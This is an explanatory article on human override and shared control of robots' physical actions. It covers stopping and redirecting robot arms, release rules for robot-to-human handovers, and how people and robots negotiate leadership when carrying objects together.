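# Human Override and Shared Control of an AI System's Physical Actions

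## What does it mean to share control of a moving object with a machine?

In shared control, a person and a machine both influence the same movement, either at the same time or in turns. It is used in cars that help with steering, powered wheelchairs, surgical robots, and factory arms that carry parts together with a worker. In a human override, the person's action prevails over what the machine was doing or about to do. Designers have to decide who moves what, when control passes between the person and the machine, and how the person can change or stop a movement already under way.

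Suppose a person and a robot hold opposite ends of a box and carry it across a room towards a shelf. Halfway there, the person can let the robot continue. She can push the box to the left to avoid a chair, and expect the robot to keep lifting while it changes course. She can take the box and put it somewhere else herself. Or she can stop the robot because a child has run in front of it.

Pushing the box around the chair is an example of redirecting, which means changing where or how the machine moves while it keeps working. In a takeover, control passes from the machine to the person during a task, and a stop ends the movement altogether. All three are overrides, and each requires something different from the machine. To be redirected, the robot has to detect a sideways push and turn it into a new direction while still bearing its share of the weight. In a takeover, it has to give up its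 own plan. If the person wants to walk off with the box, the gripper also has to open, but only once she has the full weight. The robot can also stay attached and carry the box while she steers. A stop has to work even when the software that interprets pushes is faulty, so an emergency stop halts the machine regardless of its normal control program. The person can also let the robot carry on, but she can only choose this sensibly if she can tell what it is about to do.

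A mechanism built for one of these purposes works badly for the others. A gripper that opened at every firm tug would drop the box whenever the person tried to steer it, and a robot that froze at every push couldn't be steered at all. Engineers therefore have to think about the override cue, which is the pull, push, gesture, word or button press a person uses to show that she wants to override. A pull on a box is a rather ambiguous cue, because the force may be much the same in each case.

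A partner's control authority is how much that partner's input determines the object's motion. The simplest designs set this with a single number. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a weight between 0 and 1 that divides the command between the person and the automatic controller. The partner who exerts more effort does not necessarily have more authority. The survey includes a two-armed robot that estimates the weight of a jointly carried object and automatically compensates for it, while the force of the person's hands sets the direction. The person therefore has most of the control over where the object goes, even though the robot does most of the lifting.

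### Acting by turns and acting at once

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022), a survey of 55 systems, reserves the term "shared control" for close coupling, in which a person and an AI system both command the same machine through the same interface in real time. A map application that suggests a destination does not qualify, because it does not control the steering.

Even when a person and a machine are closely coupled, they need not act at the same time. *Tangible Collaboration* (Zuckerman, Press and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes turn-taking, in which a person and a motorised object move the same parts one after the other, from joint actuation, in which both move them at exactly the same time. Cimolino and Graham make a similar distinction between systems that select one partner's command and systems that combine the two. The two distinctions do not quite match,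 because both partners can act at once while the system follows only one of them. For example, a rider may hold a wheelchair's joystick forward while the chair's software, which has detected traffic ahead, turns the chair right along the pavement. Only the software's command reaches the wheels. In a car with lane-keeping assistance, the driver's hands and a motor can turn the steering wheel together, and the wheel follows their combined effort.

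A jointly held box is more like the steering wheel than the joystick. Software can discard a joystick command before it reaches the motors, but it can't keep a person's force from acting directly on the box. Her force and the robot's add together until the robot goes slack or lets go, which are the only ways it can leave the movement to her.

### Four steps from user to system

In 2016 Majken Kirkegaard Rasmussen and colleagues published a scale of control for shape-changing objects: phones, lamps, tables and the like that move or deform under their own power. Aarhus University's *ReFlex*, the project behind the scale, was a mobile phone that changes shape. The scale has four steps:

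1. Directly controlled: the object moves in response to the user's explicit actions.
2. Negotiated: user and object settle the movement between them. Zuckerman and colleagues describe this as an arrangement in which either can take control at any time.
3. Indirectly controlled: the movement follows from the user's actions without an explicit command.
4. System controlled: the object moves entirely by its own program.

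Under direct control, the robot at the other end of the box would move only as the person pushes, like a power-assisted trolley. Under negotiated control, it would head for the shelf, and she could pull it off course or let it continue. Under indirect control, it might raise its end without being told to because she has begun to climb a step. Under system control, it would follow its own route and she would have to go with it.

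Negotiation probably comes before indirect control, even though a negotiating machine can take control of the object, because a person who negotiates acts on the movement deliberately, whereas a person with indirect control may not know that she is having any effect. The steps describe modes of control, and one machine can offer several. *MoLux* (2022), a shape-changing lamp for the home, offered direct, indirect and negotiated control.

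Rasmussen's scale ranks who drives the movement, but doesn't cover whether the person can interrupt it. A fully system-controlled robot may have a stop button within easy reach, while a robot that negotiates with the person may have none. The step on the scale can also differ between parts of a task. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that authority over decisions can vary between gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. For example, the robot might find the free shelves, the person might pick one, and both might lift.

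Most of this vocabulary comes from work on distant robots. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces "shared control" to work on space operations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Signal delays and poor sensing often ruled out direct steering, and robots were not reliable enough to work alone. Researchers used the term alongside "traded control", in which the person and machine take turns. "Shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, again largely in space robotics. Selvaggio and colleagues use "shared control" where a person sets the division of authority and "shared autonomy" where the system adjusts it automatically, while Hagenow and colleagues treat the terms as interchangeable. Only 30 of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues classified had the person move the robot by hand, while 54 used joysticks, keyboards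 and similar devices.

### Stiff arms, compliant arms and force sensors

When the person pushes the box, the resistance she feels depends on how the robot holds its position. A stiff robot resists almost any departure from its planned position, while a compliant one yields to an outside force. Engineers often make an arm imitate a spring connecting its actual position to its planned one, so it pushes back harder the further someone pushes it away. The spring's stiffness is the force needed to move the arm a given distance. A push of 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, moves an arm with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre by 4 millimetres. At 200 newtons per metre, the same push moves it 10 centimetres.

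Compliance can come from soft materials and springs in the joints, or from software. The two usual software methods are impedance control, which measures how far the arm is from its planned position and commands a force, and admittance control, which measures the force on the arm and commands a movement.

A person can push a compliant arm off its planned path, but the arm's simulated spring pulls it back as soon as she stops pushing, so the box she has just steered around the chair may swing back into it. For her push to have a lasting effect, the controller has to change the plan, which requires some rule for interpreting what she meant by the push. A compliant arm also places the box less exactly, and it sags if the controller's estimate of the load is wrong.

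Force sensors provide some of the information such a rule needs. A sensor at the robot's wrist measures the size and direction of the pushes and twists that reach it, but does not identify their source. A five-kilogram box hanging from the gripper pulls down with about 49 newtons, and the reading changes when the box speeds up, slows down or scrapes along a wall. The controller has to subtract the forces it can predict and interpret the rest. If the load suddenly falls by 20 newtons, the person may be lifting harder, or the box may have come to rest on the edge of the shelf. The wrist sensor also registers little or nothing when somebody shoves the robot's elbow. To detect that, the robot needs sensors in its joints or an estimate of the load from the current in its motors.

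### When the controller learns from data

In a conventional industrial robot, an engineer writes the program that turns sensor readings into movements. A learned policy is a controller that learns this mapping from data, often recordings of people guiding a robot through the task. A vision-language-action model is a large learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the box on the top shelf", and outputs robot movements.

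Many of these policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, and the robot carries out part of it before the policy takes in new sensor readings. Chunks make motion smoother and give a large model time to compute, but between readings, nothing the person does can change the plan. Suppose a chunk holds 50 movements, the robot carries out 50 per second, and it completes half the chunk before taking new images. A hand that comes into view just after the last image then has no effect on the plan for half a second, plus the time the model needs to compute the next chunk.

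A faster controller underneath the policy, which may adjust the motors hundreds of times per second, can make the arm yield to a push before the next chunk of actions begins, if someone designed it to. Whether the push affects that next chunk depends on what the policy receives. If its only inputs are camera images and arm positions, it gets no measurement of force. The inputs show only an arm in an unexpected place, perhaps with a hand on it, and the next chunk may steer the arm straight back to where it was going. Telling the robot to stop is no safer on its own, because "stop", given as an instruction to a vision-language-action model, is one more input to a trained system, and the robot's response depends on the training.

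### Cancelling a program and stopping a box

Software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, also have overrides. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, separate interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user takes control of the work. They point out that a designer still has to decide what happens to an action in progress. The agent could abort at once, finish the current step, or roll back what it has done.

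Aborting, finishing the step and rolling back are all harder when the robot is holding a box in the air. A moving robot can't stop instantly, because it has momentum. If it is travelling at one metre per second, takes a tenth of a second to react and brakes at five metres per second squared, it covers 20 centimetres before it stops, half of them before it starts to brake. It must not finish the step if the person's fingers are between the box and the shelf. Rolling back requires a new movement, through space the person may have since stepped into. Even after the robot stops, it has to keep holding the box up, which is one reason stopping can be dangerous.

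Robots and software agents can both do things that cannot be undone, such as breaking a vase or sending an email. Mirsky and colleagues list reversibility and actions already underway among the things that any transfer of control has to take into account. The main difference with a robot is that the person overriding it is within its reach. To correct it by hand, she often has to move closer, where it could crush her hands.

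### Able, permitted, and in control

A person can override a machine with a button or a compliant arm only if she can reach it, is strong enough to use it, acts in time, and gives a cue that the controller recognises. Even then, she may not be permitted to. Mirsky and colleagues describe people as supervisors, operators, peers or bystanders, with different responsibilities and opportunities to influence a system. Opportunity and permission can easily belong to different people. A bystander, someone within the machine's reach who neither owns nor operates it, may be able to shove the arm aside although nobody has authorised her to redirect its work. The supervisor who has that authority may be across the room.

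A person can feel in control of a movement that a machine triggers. Cimolino and Graham describe a device that stimulates the forearm muscles so that the wearer's hand closes on a falling ruler faster than she could manage unaided. If the device acts before she notices the fall, she may not feel that she made the catch. Its designers delayed the stimulation to preserve that feeling, though the device triggers the movement either way.

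Conversely, a person may have a working override and still feel that she lacks control, because she cannot tell when the machine will next move. Zuckerman and colleagues list this unpredictability among the difficulties of sharing an object with a motor. They also list being unable to reject the machine's attempt to take control, and being unable to pass control to the machine when the person would rather let go. The last difficulty is easy to overlook when discussing override, but someone who has taken over a heavy box and is getting tired needs a way to give the load back.

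## How does a robot know when to let go of an object it is handing over?

When a robot hands someone a mug, control of the mug has to pass completely from the robot to the person, which takes about half a second between two people. The mug will fall if the gripper opens before the person has hold of it, but if the gripper stays shut, they have to pull against its motor. The robot therefore needs a release rule, which turns sensor readings into a decision to open the gripper. Several of these rules copy how people hand things over.

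### How two people pass an object

A handover between two people starts when the giver holds out the object and the receiver reaches for it. The giver's movement already matters during the reach. Keenan and Dessing (2025), in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, had people take a peg from a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. Participants did better when the arm slowed smoothly at the end of its movement and when they could see early which way round the peg would arrive.

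Next, the receiver's fingers touch the object with a slight bump. In *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object* (Controzzi, Singh and colleagues, 2018), 14 people held out a small block while an experimenter took it at three different speeds. The givers began to loosen their grip on contact at every speed, and they loosened it faster when the experimenter's hand approached faster. *Enhancing Object Release Fluency in Robot to Human Handover* (Penzotti and Controzzi, 2025) reports that the average lag between contact and loosening was about 30 milliseconds. That is too short for the givers to have reacted to the touch, so they must have timed the release by watching the hand approach. They started later when blindfolded.

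The object's weight then shifts from the giver to the receiver. Load force is the share of the weight that each person carries, and grip force is how hard each of them squeezes. Through friction, two fingers that press on opposite sides of an object with a force *N* each can hold up at most 2*μN*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between skin and surface. If a bottle weighs 5 newtons and *μ* is 0.5, the giver has to squeeze with at least 5 newtons from each side. Once the receiver carries half the weight, the giver needs only 2.5 newtons from each side.

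In *Grip forces and load forces in handovers*, Chan, Parker and colleagues (2012) measured grip force and load force while 18 people, working in pairs, passed weighted objects to each other. Giver and receiver adjusted their grips to the changing load in much the same way. According to *Object Handovers*, a review of the field by Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020), grip force varied linearly with load force except when one partner carried very little of the weight. In *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers*, Medina, Duvallet and colleagues found nearly the same linear relationship in their own recordings. They also saw the giver's hand sink and the receiver's hand rise during the transfer.

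The exception at low loads is important for the last step, the release. Medina and colleagues describe measurements by Chan and colleagues in which the giver keeps squeezing for a moment after the load has fallen to about zero. The receiver controls how fast the weight is transferred and adjusts that speed to how heavy the object is. Chan and colleagues call this an implicit social contract, in which the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the efficiency of the handover.

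This probably works partly because the giver never has to make an all-or-nothing choice. If the receiver loses hold halfway, the giver bears more of the weight again, and a grip that follows the load tightens. Chan (2012), in *A human-inspired controller for robot-human object handovers*, programmed a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to adjust its grip this way and found the handovers more efficient and more intuitive than those with existing controllers. But many robots can't do this because their grippers can only open or stay shut.

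The human measurements are also limited. *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* found only four studies that recorded grip forces.

### Waiting for a pull

The simplest rule is for the robot to open its gripper when the person pulls hard enough. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) used a threshold of 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object. A sensor at the robot's wrist measured the pull along the direction of the handover. The 68 participants, who had never physically interacted with the robot before, helped it fill a shelf. The researchers had programmed the robot to fail at certain objects, and after some of these failures it held the object out and said, "Can you please take the object back?" If nobody pulled hard enough within ten seconds of the request, the gripper opened anyway.

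Some people pulled the object free within three seconds of touching it. Others held it gently while they worked out how the robot let go, then pulled harder when they saw that it hadn't. A third group held on with little or no pull, and some of them told the robot to let go. The robot didn't respond to speech, so they had to wait until the ten seconds ran out. Everyone had been asked to take the object, but under the robot's rule only a pull counted as taking it.

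Over the session, 48 of the 68 people also changed how they took objects, and 27 of those switched between pulling and not pulling. Khanna and colleagues counted changes in both directions together, so their totals don't show how many people learned the robot's rule and how many grew more cautious.

The timeout helps a person who doesn't pull, but it opens the gripper whether or not anyone is holding the object. In this experiment, the gripper had a wide base that kept the object from falling. An ordinary gripper with the same timeout would drop a glass that nobody had taken.

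A pull threshold can also make the robot let go too early, when somebody knocks the object or catches it with a sleeve. Lowering the threshold means people don't have to pull as hard, but it makes these accidents more common. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) tested a rule that opened the gripper at a force of 1 newton in any direction. Twelve blindfolded people each took ten objects from a robot arm under each of three rules, for 120 handovers per rule. Three judges who did not know which rule was in use watched the videos and voted on whether the person had a firm grasp when the gripper opened.

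Under the 1-newton rule, the person had a firm grasp in 81 of 120 handovers (67.5%). The gripper often opened almost as soon as the object touched a hand. One participant thought the system "might be too confident to drop items".

### Waiting for the weight to go

A robot can instead wait until the person has taken the weight, which is closer to what human givers do. In the second rule that Li and colleagues tested, the gripper opened when the person lifted with a force of at least 80% of the object's weight or half a newton, whichever was greater. This rule succeeded 65% of the time, slightly less often than the 1-newton rule, and it failed in two opposite ways.

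Under the rule, a person must lift with a force of 8 newtons to release an object that weighs 10 newtons (about a kilogram). Participants struggled to take heavy objects, and when they didn't lift hard, the gripper never opened and they eventually gave up. A toothbrush may weigh only 0.2 newtons, so the half-newton minimum applies, and a nudge from below can easily supply that. The robot therefore dropped light objects on people. Several participants complained that they couldn't predict what the robot would do next.

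This rule is cruder than the human one because the gripper in the experiment could not adjust its grip force in real time. The 65% figure therefore doesn't measure how well Chan's controller works, although Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same simplification did not lower the success rate.

A robot that waits for the load to shift before loosening its grip starts to let go later than a person would. In every experimental setting of *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023), the receiver's grip became stronger than the giver's before the load shifted.

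### Moving the object to test the grip

Both of these rules depend on the person taking a particular action, such as pulling or lifting. In the method Li and colleagues propose, the robot acts instead. When its sensor registers contact, the robot moves the object slightly up and down, by at most about two centimetres each way, and measures how the hand pushes back. Fingers wrapped around a mug resist in both directions, while a palm that happens to lie under it resists only when the mug moves down.

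The robot describes this resistance with two slopes:

*f* = *a* · *u* when *u* is upward, and *f* = *b* · *u* when *u* is downward

Here *u* is the vertical velocity the robot is trying to reach, and *f* is the vertical force from the person's hand. A slope near zero means the hand offers no resistance in that direction. The robot starts out uncertain about both slopes, so it keeps a probability distribution over them and updates it 200 times per second from roughly the last second of measurements. If it has only moved downwards so far, it has no data about *a* and cannot tell a firm grasp from a palm underneath. It therefore chooses the small movement that should reduce its uncertainty most, which in this case is upwards.

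The gripper opens when the robot calculates, with 99% confidence, that the hand could supply three forces: half the object's weight, half a newton upwards and half a newton downwards. For a mug that weighs 4 newtons, the person must be able to bear 2 newtons. For the toothbrush, half the weight is only 0.1 newtons, so the two half-newton forces are the harder requirements to meet. A nudge from below can't meet both, because it supplies no downward force.

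With this method, the person had a firm grasp at release in 117 of 120 handovers (97.5%). However, it works only for rigid objects, the test takes time, and a strong sideways push can create enough friction to resemble a grasp. The blindfolds may have made the simpler rules look worse than they would in ordinary use, since people who can see the gripper opening can often catch a dropped object.

The new method did less well on the questionnaires. Participants rated its usability at 63.5 out of 100, against 67.9 for the 1-newton rule, and reported a slightly lower workload with the 1-newton rule. Li and colleagues treat the scores as comparable, which is reasonable given how small the differences are. Still, although the 1-newton rule let go too early about a third of the time, participants rated it no worse. One of them said that the more careful robot sometimes took too long to check.

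A firm grasp also doesn't establish that a person wants the object. She may be steadying it, or holding one end of a box to steer it. A grip test would probably have worked for the people who held on without pulling and told the robot to let go, because they wanted the object. But if someone were only steadying the box, the same test would make the robot release it at the wrong moment.

### Telling a tug from a take

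Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, instead want the robot to keep its grip when a person holds the object without pulling. In their experiment, a vision-language-action model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, controls ergoCub, a humanoid robot that holds a box between its two hands. The team trained the model further on recordings of handovers in which an operator steered the robot remotely while eight people took the box. Before taking it properly, these people often tapped it, pulled it in the wrong direction, or pulled and stopped again, so the training data also included false alarms.

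Sensors in the robot's fingertips measured the forces on the box. A single reading can't distinguish a quick tug from the start of a long pull, so the team trained a separate network to compress about 0.9 seconds of readings into 24 numbers, which the model received along with its camera images and joint positions. They first tested this on ten recorded interactions full of shakes, taps and pushes in the wrong direction. A model that received only the current forces predicted a hand opening wide enough for release 51 times, and one that received the recent history did so 3 times.

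The robot's hands were also compliant, so they gave way to a pull before the model had decided anything.

Ten new participants then each did ten trials with each of three versions of the system, for a total of 300 trials. In half of the trials, called release-expected, the robot was supposed to let go. These included an ordinary grasp and pull, a grasp and pull after the participant had put the box back on the table, a weak or slow pull, and a pull after the robot had bent forward to follow someone stepping back. In the other half, called hold-expected, the robot had to keep hold of the box for 30 seconds while people grasped it without pulling, tapped it, pushed it steadily in the wrong direction, or gave it short tugs.

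| Version | Correct outcome | Median delay before release | Peak pull before release | Satisfaction (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch history and compliance | 93% | 1.70 s | 4.07 N | 6.2 |
| Compliance, no touch | 54% | 2.35 s | 4.67 N | 3.3 |
| Touch history, no compliance | 82% | 2.00 s | 4.74 N | 4.7 |

The version without touch data scored 54%, only slightly better than the 50% a robot would have scored by letting go at every contact, since half the trials called for release. Part of the problem was the robot's compliance, because without touch data the model could mistake the robot's own yielding for somebody taking the box. When people grasped the box without pulling, this version kept hold of it in only one trial out of ten.

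The version without compliance made better decisions, but it was stiff. People sometimes dragged the box out of the robot's hands before the robot had opened them, and the box fell in 4% of trials.

The full system got seven of the ten trial types right every time. It did worst on the short tug, where it correctly held on in six of ten trials. A few of its errors are debatable. In one short-tug trial the participant pulled for about two seconds, and in another trial where the robot was expected to hold on, someone pulled steadily in the direction they would take the object. A human giver would probably have let go in both cases.

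In one trial, the touch history let the robot distinguish brief pulls from a sustained one. The participant grasped the box and gave it two brief pulls, each peaking at 3.8 newtons and lasting about 0.2 seconds, and the robot's hands stayed closed. The participant then pulled with the same force for about 1.5 seconds, and the hands opened.

With Khanna and colleagues' 3-newton threshold, the robot would have let go at the first tug, assuming its wrist sensor measured the same force as the fingertips. Raising the threshold to 4 newtons would have kept the hands closed during the tugs, but also during the real pull. No threshold on force alone can separate the tugs from the real pull, because their peak forces are equal and they differ only in how long they last.

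A far simpler rule would also have separated them: the robot could open its hands once the pull had stayed above 3 newtons for a full second. Marra and colleagues compared their system only with reduced versions of itself, so their results show that touch history helps this model, but not that the task requires a learned model. The simpler rule might fail on pulls that never reach 3 newtons, whereas the learned system coped with weak pulls. Including the rule in the comparison would have been useful.

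The full system is also slow. Its median delay of 1.70 seconds is more than three times as long as two people need for the whole transfer. The model learned some of this delay from its training recordings, in which the operator let go about a second after the participant announced the real pull. Some may also come from the model's action chunks, since it carries out 0.8 seconds of movement before taking in new readings.

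### Too early or too late

The longer a robot waits, the better its evidence that the person has the object, and the longer she has to pull. Suppose the robot puts the probability that she is ready at *p*. Letting go risks a drop, with probability 1 − *p*. Holding on makes her struggle, with probability *p*. If a drop costs *D* and a further moment of struggle costs *H*, the robot should let go when

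*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If dropping the object is nine times as bad as making the receiver pull a little longer, the robot should wait until it is 90% sure. For a cushion, the two may be about equally bad, and 50% is enough. A single threshold for every object is therefore hard to defend, and so is one for every person. In the humanoid experiment, nine of the ten participants ranked the full system first. The tenth preferred the version without touch because it felt smoother, though all ten rated the full system the safest.

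Several experiments suggest that people dislike waiting for the robot to let go. In a second study by Controzzi and colleagues, 11 people took an object from a robotic hand. They found the handover more fluent when the hand reacted sooner and opened faster, and they rarely thought it too fast. Penzotti and Controzzi had the gripper start to open on contact, even while the arm was still moving. The robot recorded the largest force on its wrist while the person's hand was more than 50 centimetres away, and let go when the force exceeded that maximum by half. Penzotti and Controzzi reported no failed handovers in 180 trials. Participants felt that a slow-opening gripper lagged behind them. A gripper that matched its opening speed to the person's reach did no better overall than one that always opened fast.

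These results probably overstate the case for letting go quickly. Everyone in these experiments meant to take the object, and nobody was told to brush against it by accident, so a fast robot had few chances to let go by mistake. There is also some evidence against a fast release. Controzzi and colleagues cite earlier work by Chan's group in which people did not find a handover safe or coordinated when the robot finished letting go the moment they had balanced the object's weight. Perhaps they missed the brief extra grip that human givers provide.

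Holding on is not a safe default. Ortenzi and colleagues point out that a badly timed release can also pull the person along with the object. Someone who takes a box from a robot because a child is in the way is attempting an override, and a robot that keeps its grip for another two seconds blocks that override for as long as it holds on.

Some designs reduce the consequences of letting go too soon or too late. A compliant arm resists the person's pull less while the robot is still deciding whether to let go. A wide gripper base catches an object that the robot releases too soon. A gripper that can vary its squeeze can loosen gradually, as people do. The robot must still decide when to let go, and a compliant arm makes that decision harder if the robot has no sense of touch.

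### Ten people and one box

The 60% success rate on short tugs comes from only ten trials, one per participant, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83% (a standard 95% interval). The 97.5% rate for the grip test is a more precise estimate because it comes from 120 handovers. That still means one bad release in 40, so a household robot that handed over 20 things a day would make that mistake every other day on average.

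The two headline figures also can't be compared, because Li and colleagues count releasing an object into a firm grasp as a success, while Marra and colleagues count it as a failure if the person hasn't pulled. Ortenzi and colleagues had already complained in 2020 that handover experiments lacked common procedures and measures, and that most used only one class of object. The humanoid experiment used a box, and the grip test covered 30 objects but left out soft, heavy and very small ones.

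The choice of participants matters at least as much. The average age in the experiment by Penzotti and Controzzi was 29, and the 11 people who took objects from the robotic hand were all men. Neither the grip-test study nor the humanoid study describes any participants with a tremor or weak hands, although such people are among the most likely users of a robot that fetches things. The humanoid might register a tremor as a series of short tugs, and a person with weak hands might not be able to keep pulling for a second and a half.

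None of these experiments followed people over weeks of use, though most of the participants who helped fill the shelf changed how they took objects within eight handovers. Someone who lives with a robot that is slow to let go may learn either to pull steadily and wait or to yank the object.

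## Who leads when two partners move the same object, and what happens when they disagree?

Unlike in a handover, two partners carrying a table both keep hold of it, and their combined forces determine how it moves. Researchers usually call the partner with more influence over the motion the leader and the other the follower. Two people may agree on a destination aloud, but they settle much of the rest through the forces they feel through the table. A robot carrying one end also has to respond to those forces, including when the person pushes against its plan.

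### How two people settle roles without speaking

Reed, Peshkin and colleagues (2004), in *Initial Studies in Human-Robot-Human Interaction*, studied this with a two-handled crank, which stood in for tasks such as lifting and positioning a long board. Each person turned one handle and felt the forces and movements the other produced. Their goals could differ slightly, in which case they had to negotiate through the crank.

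*Cooperative Physical Human-Human and Human-Robot Interaction* (2012), a book chapter on pairs who could neither see nor speak to each other, reports that people generally prefer to work alone on tasks that require accuracy. Participants saw their partner as an impediment, even though the pair frequently performed better than either person alone.

Specialisation probably explains part of the improvement. Reed and Peshkin (2008), in *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams*, recorded the force each partner applied and found that one typically did more to get the crank moving while the other did more to brake it. The partners could only have coordinated this division of work through the crank.

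When a robot plays one of these roles, its human partner doesn't automatically take the other. In *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction* (Reed, Patton and Peshkin, 2007), a robot replaced one partner and performed one of the typical roles. Participants believed they were working with another person, but they did not specialise as they would have with a human partner. Reed and colleagues took this to mean that people negotiate roles in a very subtle way. The robot may also have given them too little to negotiate with, if it played its part the same way whatever they did.

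People can adapt to a partner that never adapts to them, at least in how much of the work they do. In *Follow the force* (Liu, Leib and Franklin, 2023), 11 people each tilted a virtual board from one side to roll a ball into a target area, while a program controlled the other side. The program raised or lowered its side according to the ball's position and speed. An active version responded six times as strongly as a passive one.

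All 11 participants led when working with the passive program, contributing more than half of the board's tilt, and followed when working with the active one, contributing less than half. Both shares moved closer to half when participants could feel the forces on the board. Feeling the forces also improved coordination with the active program. The two sides spent more time working together, and participants followed the program's movements with less delay. Feeling the forces made no significant difference to coordination when participants were leading.

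Liu and colleagues then replaced the human with a simulated controller that traded off error against effort. It led the passive program and followed the active one, even though it weighed error and effort the same way in both cases. A person may therefore follow an active robot because that takes less effort, so her lack of resistance doesn't necessarily mean she thinks the robot has the better plan.

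### When the partners start with different plans

In the crank and board experiments, both partners were trying to reach the same target. In *Haptic Coupling to Negotiate Motion Plans*, De Vicariis, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) gave the partners different ideas of how to get there. Sixty people worked in pairs. Each person held the handle of a separate robotic device and moved a cursor clockwise through a series of points and back to the start. The partners could not see or hear each other.

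Participants first practised alone for 12 trials. Before each trial, the two partners in a pair saw different suggested paths on the screen for three seconds. They could ignore the suggestion, but most of its influence remained when it was no longer on the screen. The devices then linked the partners through a virtual elastic band for 120 trials. If their hands moved apart, both felt a pull.

In half of the experiment, the two suggested paths took about the same effort, because the difficult part came early for one partner and late for the other. Both partners adjusted their movements by similar amounts, and neither became a consistent leader. In the other half, one partner had seen a smooth circle and the other a diamond, which required a stop and a change of direction at each corner. The partner with the circle hardly changed course, while the partner with the diamond gave way.

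To identify the leader, De Vicariis and colleagues calculated the power that the elastic band transferred to each person:

*P* = **F** · **v**

Here **F** is the force of the band on the person's hand and **v** is the hand's velocity. The power *P* is negative when the hand moves against the band's pull, which means the person is leading, and positive when the band pulls the hand along, which means the person is following. For example, if the band pulls with 3 newtons against a hand moving at 0.2 metres per second, *P* is −0.6 watts. By this measure, the partners with the circle and the diamond started out about equal, and the person with the circle was leading by the end.

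The partners tended to follow the easier plan, and whoever had that plan took the lead. This makes sense when any route will do, as in this experiment, where nobody had a reason to insist on the diamond. But someone steering a box around a chair has good reason to insist on the longer route, and a robot that always settled on the easier path would move the box into the chair.

The partners' paths also remained more alike after the elastic band was removed than they had been before it was introduced. Carrying things with a robot could change how people move on their own, though the experiment lasted only about an hour.

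### Force that moves the object and force that does not

Two people who push a table in opposite directions can work hard without moving it. If both forces lie along one line, with one direction positive and the other negative, the force that moves the table is their sum. When the signs differ, the opposing force is the smaller of the two pushes. A formula that covers both cases is

*C* = (|*P*| + |*R*| − |*P* + *R*|) / 2

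where *P* is the person's force, *R* is the robot's force and *C* is the amount that each spends cancelling the other.

Suppose a person pushes an object with +10 newtons and a robot pushes it with −6 newtons. The net force is +4 newtons, so the object moves in the person's direction. The opposing force is (10 + 6 − 4) / 2 = 6 newtons, which means more than half of the person's effort goes to cancelling the robot's push. If the robot applied no force, she could produce the same net force by pushing with 4 newtons instead of 10.

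If the robot instead pushed with +6 newtons, the net force on the object would be 16 newtons, with no forces cancelling. With the same amount of force, the robot can therefore be a great help or a considerable burden, depending on whether it has the right target.

Opposing force may still be useful. Reed and Peshkin found that partners applied a steady force against each other, and compared this to tensing opposing muscles to stiffen an arm. A stiffer arm is harder to knock off course, and the same may be true of an object held by two people bracing against each other. However, the pairs had no effective joint response to brief disturbances, so the benefit remains uncertain. Opposing force may therefore mean that two partners want different things, or only that they are holding the object steady.

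### Fixed roles

A designer can avoid some contests between partners by giving each a fixed part of the task. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025), 26 people used a tool on a robot arm to remove simulated damage from a surface. They had to put the tool in the right place and press it down. If they pressed where there was no damage, they created some.

The experiment tried all four ways of dividing positioning and pressing between the person and the robot. When the robot did both, participants supervised it and pressed a button when it strayed from the damaged area, which it did on purpose at fixed points. Participants rated each arrangement on two scales from −2 to 2:

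| Who positions the tool | Who presses | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Person | Robot | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Robot | Person | −0.01 | −0.62 |
| Robot | Robot | 0.66 | 0.52 |

People most liked choosing the place while the robot supplied the force. They least liked the reverse, where the robot chose the place and they supplied the force, and would even rather let the robot do everything. They also did more accidental damage with the roles reversed than when they chose the place.

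Participants also felt much less autonomy when the robot took over positioning than when it took over pressing. While it was positioning the tool, the arm was so stiff that a sideways push of 40 newtons would have moved it only 8 millimetres. People seem to mind losing control of direction more than losing control of effort.

This favours designs like the two-armed robot that bears the weight while the person steers. But the study tested only fixed divisions of labour, and the person with the box may want to switch partway, steering past the chair and then letting the robot find the rest of the way to the shelf.

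### Roles that change during the task

A robot can switch between leading and following while it moves an object with a person. Kucukyilmaz (2013), in *Haptic Role Allocation and Intention Negotiation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this in a game in which a person and a robot tilted a virtual board to move a ball. The robot inferred from the person's force when she wanted to gain or give up control, and changed its role accordingly.

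Changing roles improved performance, made the partners more efficient and reduced the energy the person used, compared with always sharing control equally. But people found the changes acceptable only when they were smooth and transparent. In a second version of the game, Kucukyilmaz added icons and touch signals that indicated the current roles, which made the system more comfortable and easier to use, and the game more enjoyable.

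In *The Role of Roles* (2012), Mörtl, Kucukyilmaz and colleagues had people carry a table with a mobile robot. If moving the table takes 20 newtons along the line between the partners, each can supply 10, or the person can supply 5 and the robot 15. The table would move the same way even if the person pushed with 30 newtons and the robot held back with 10, although this wastes effort. Because many divisions of force produce the same motion, the robot's designer has to choose one.

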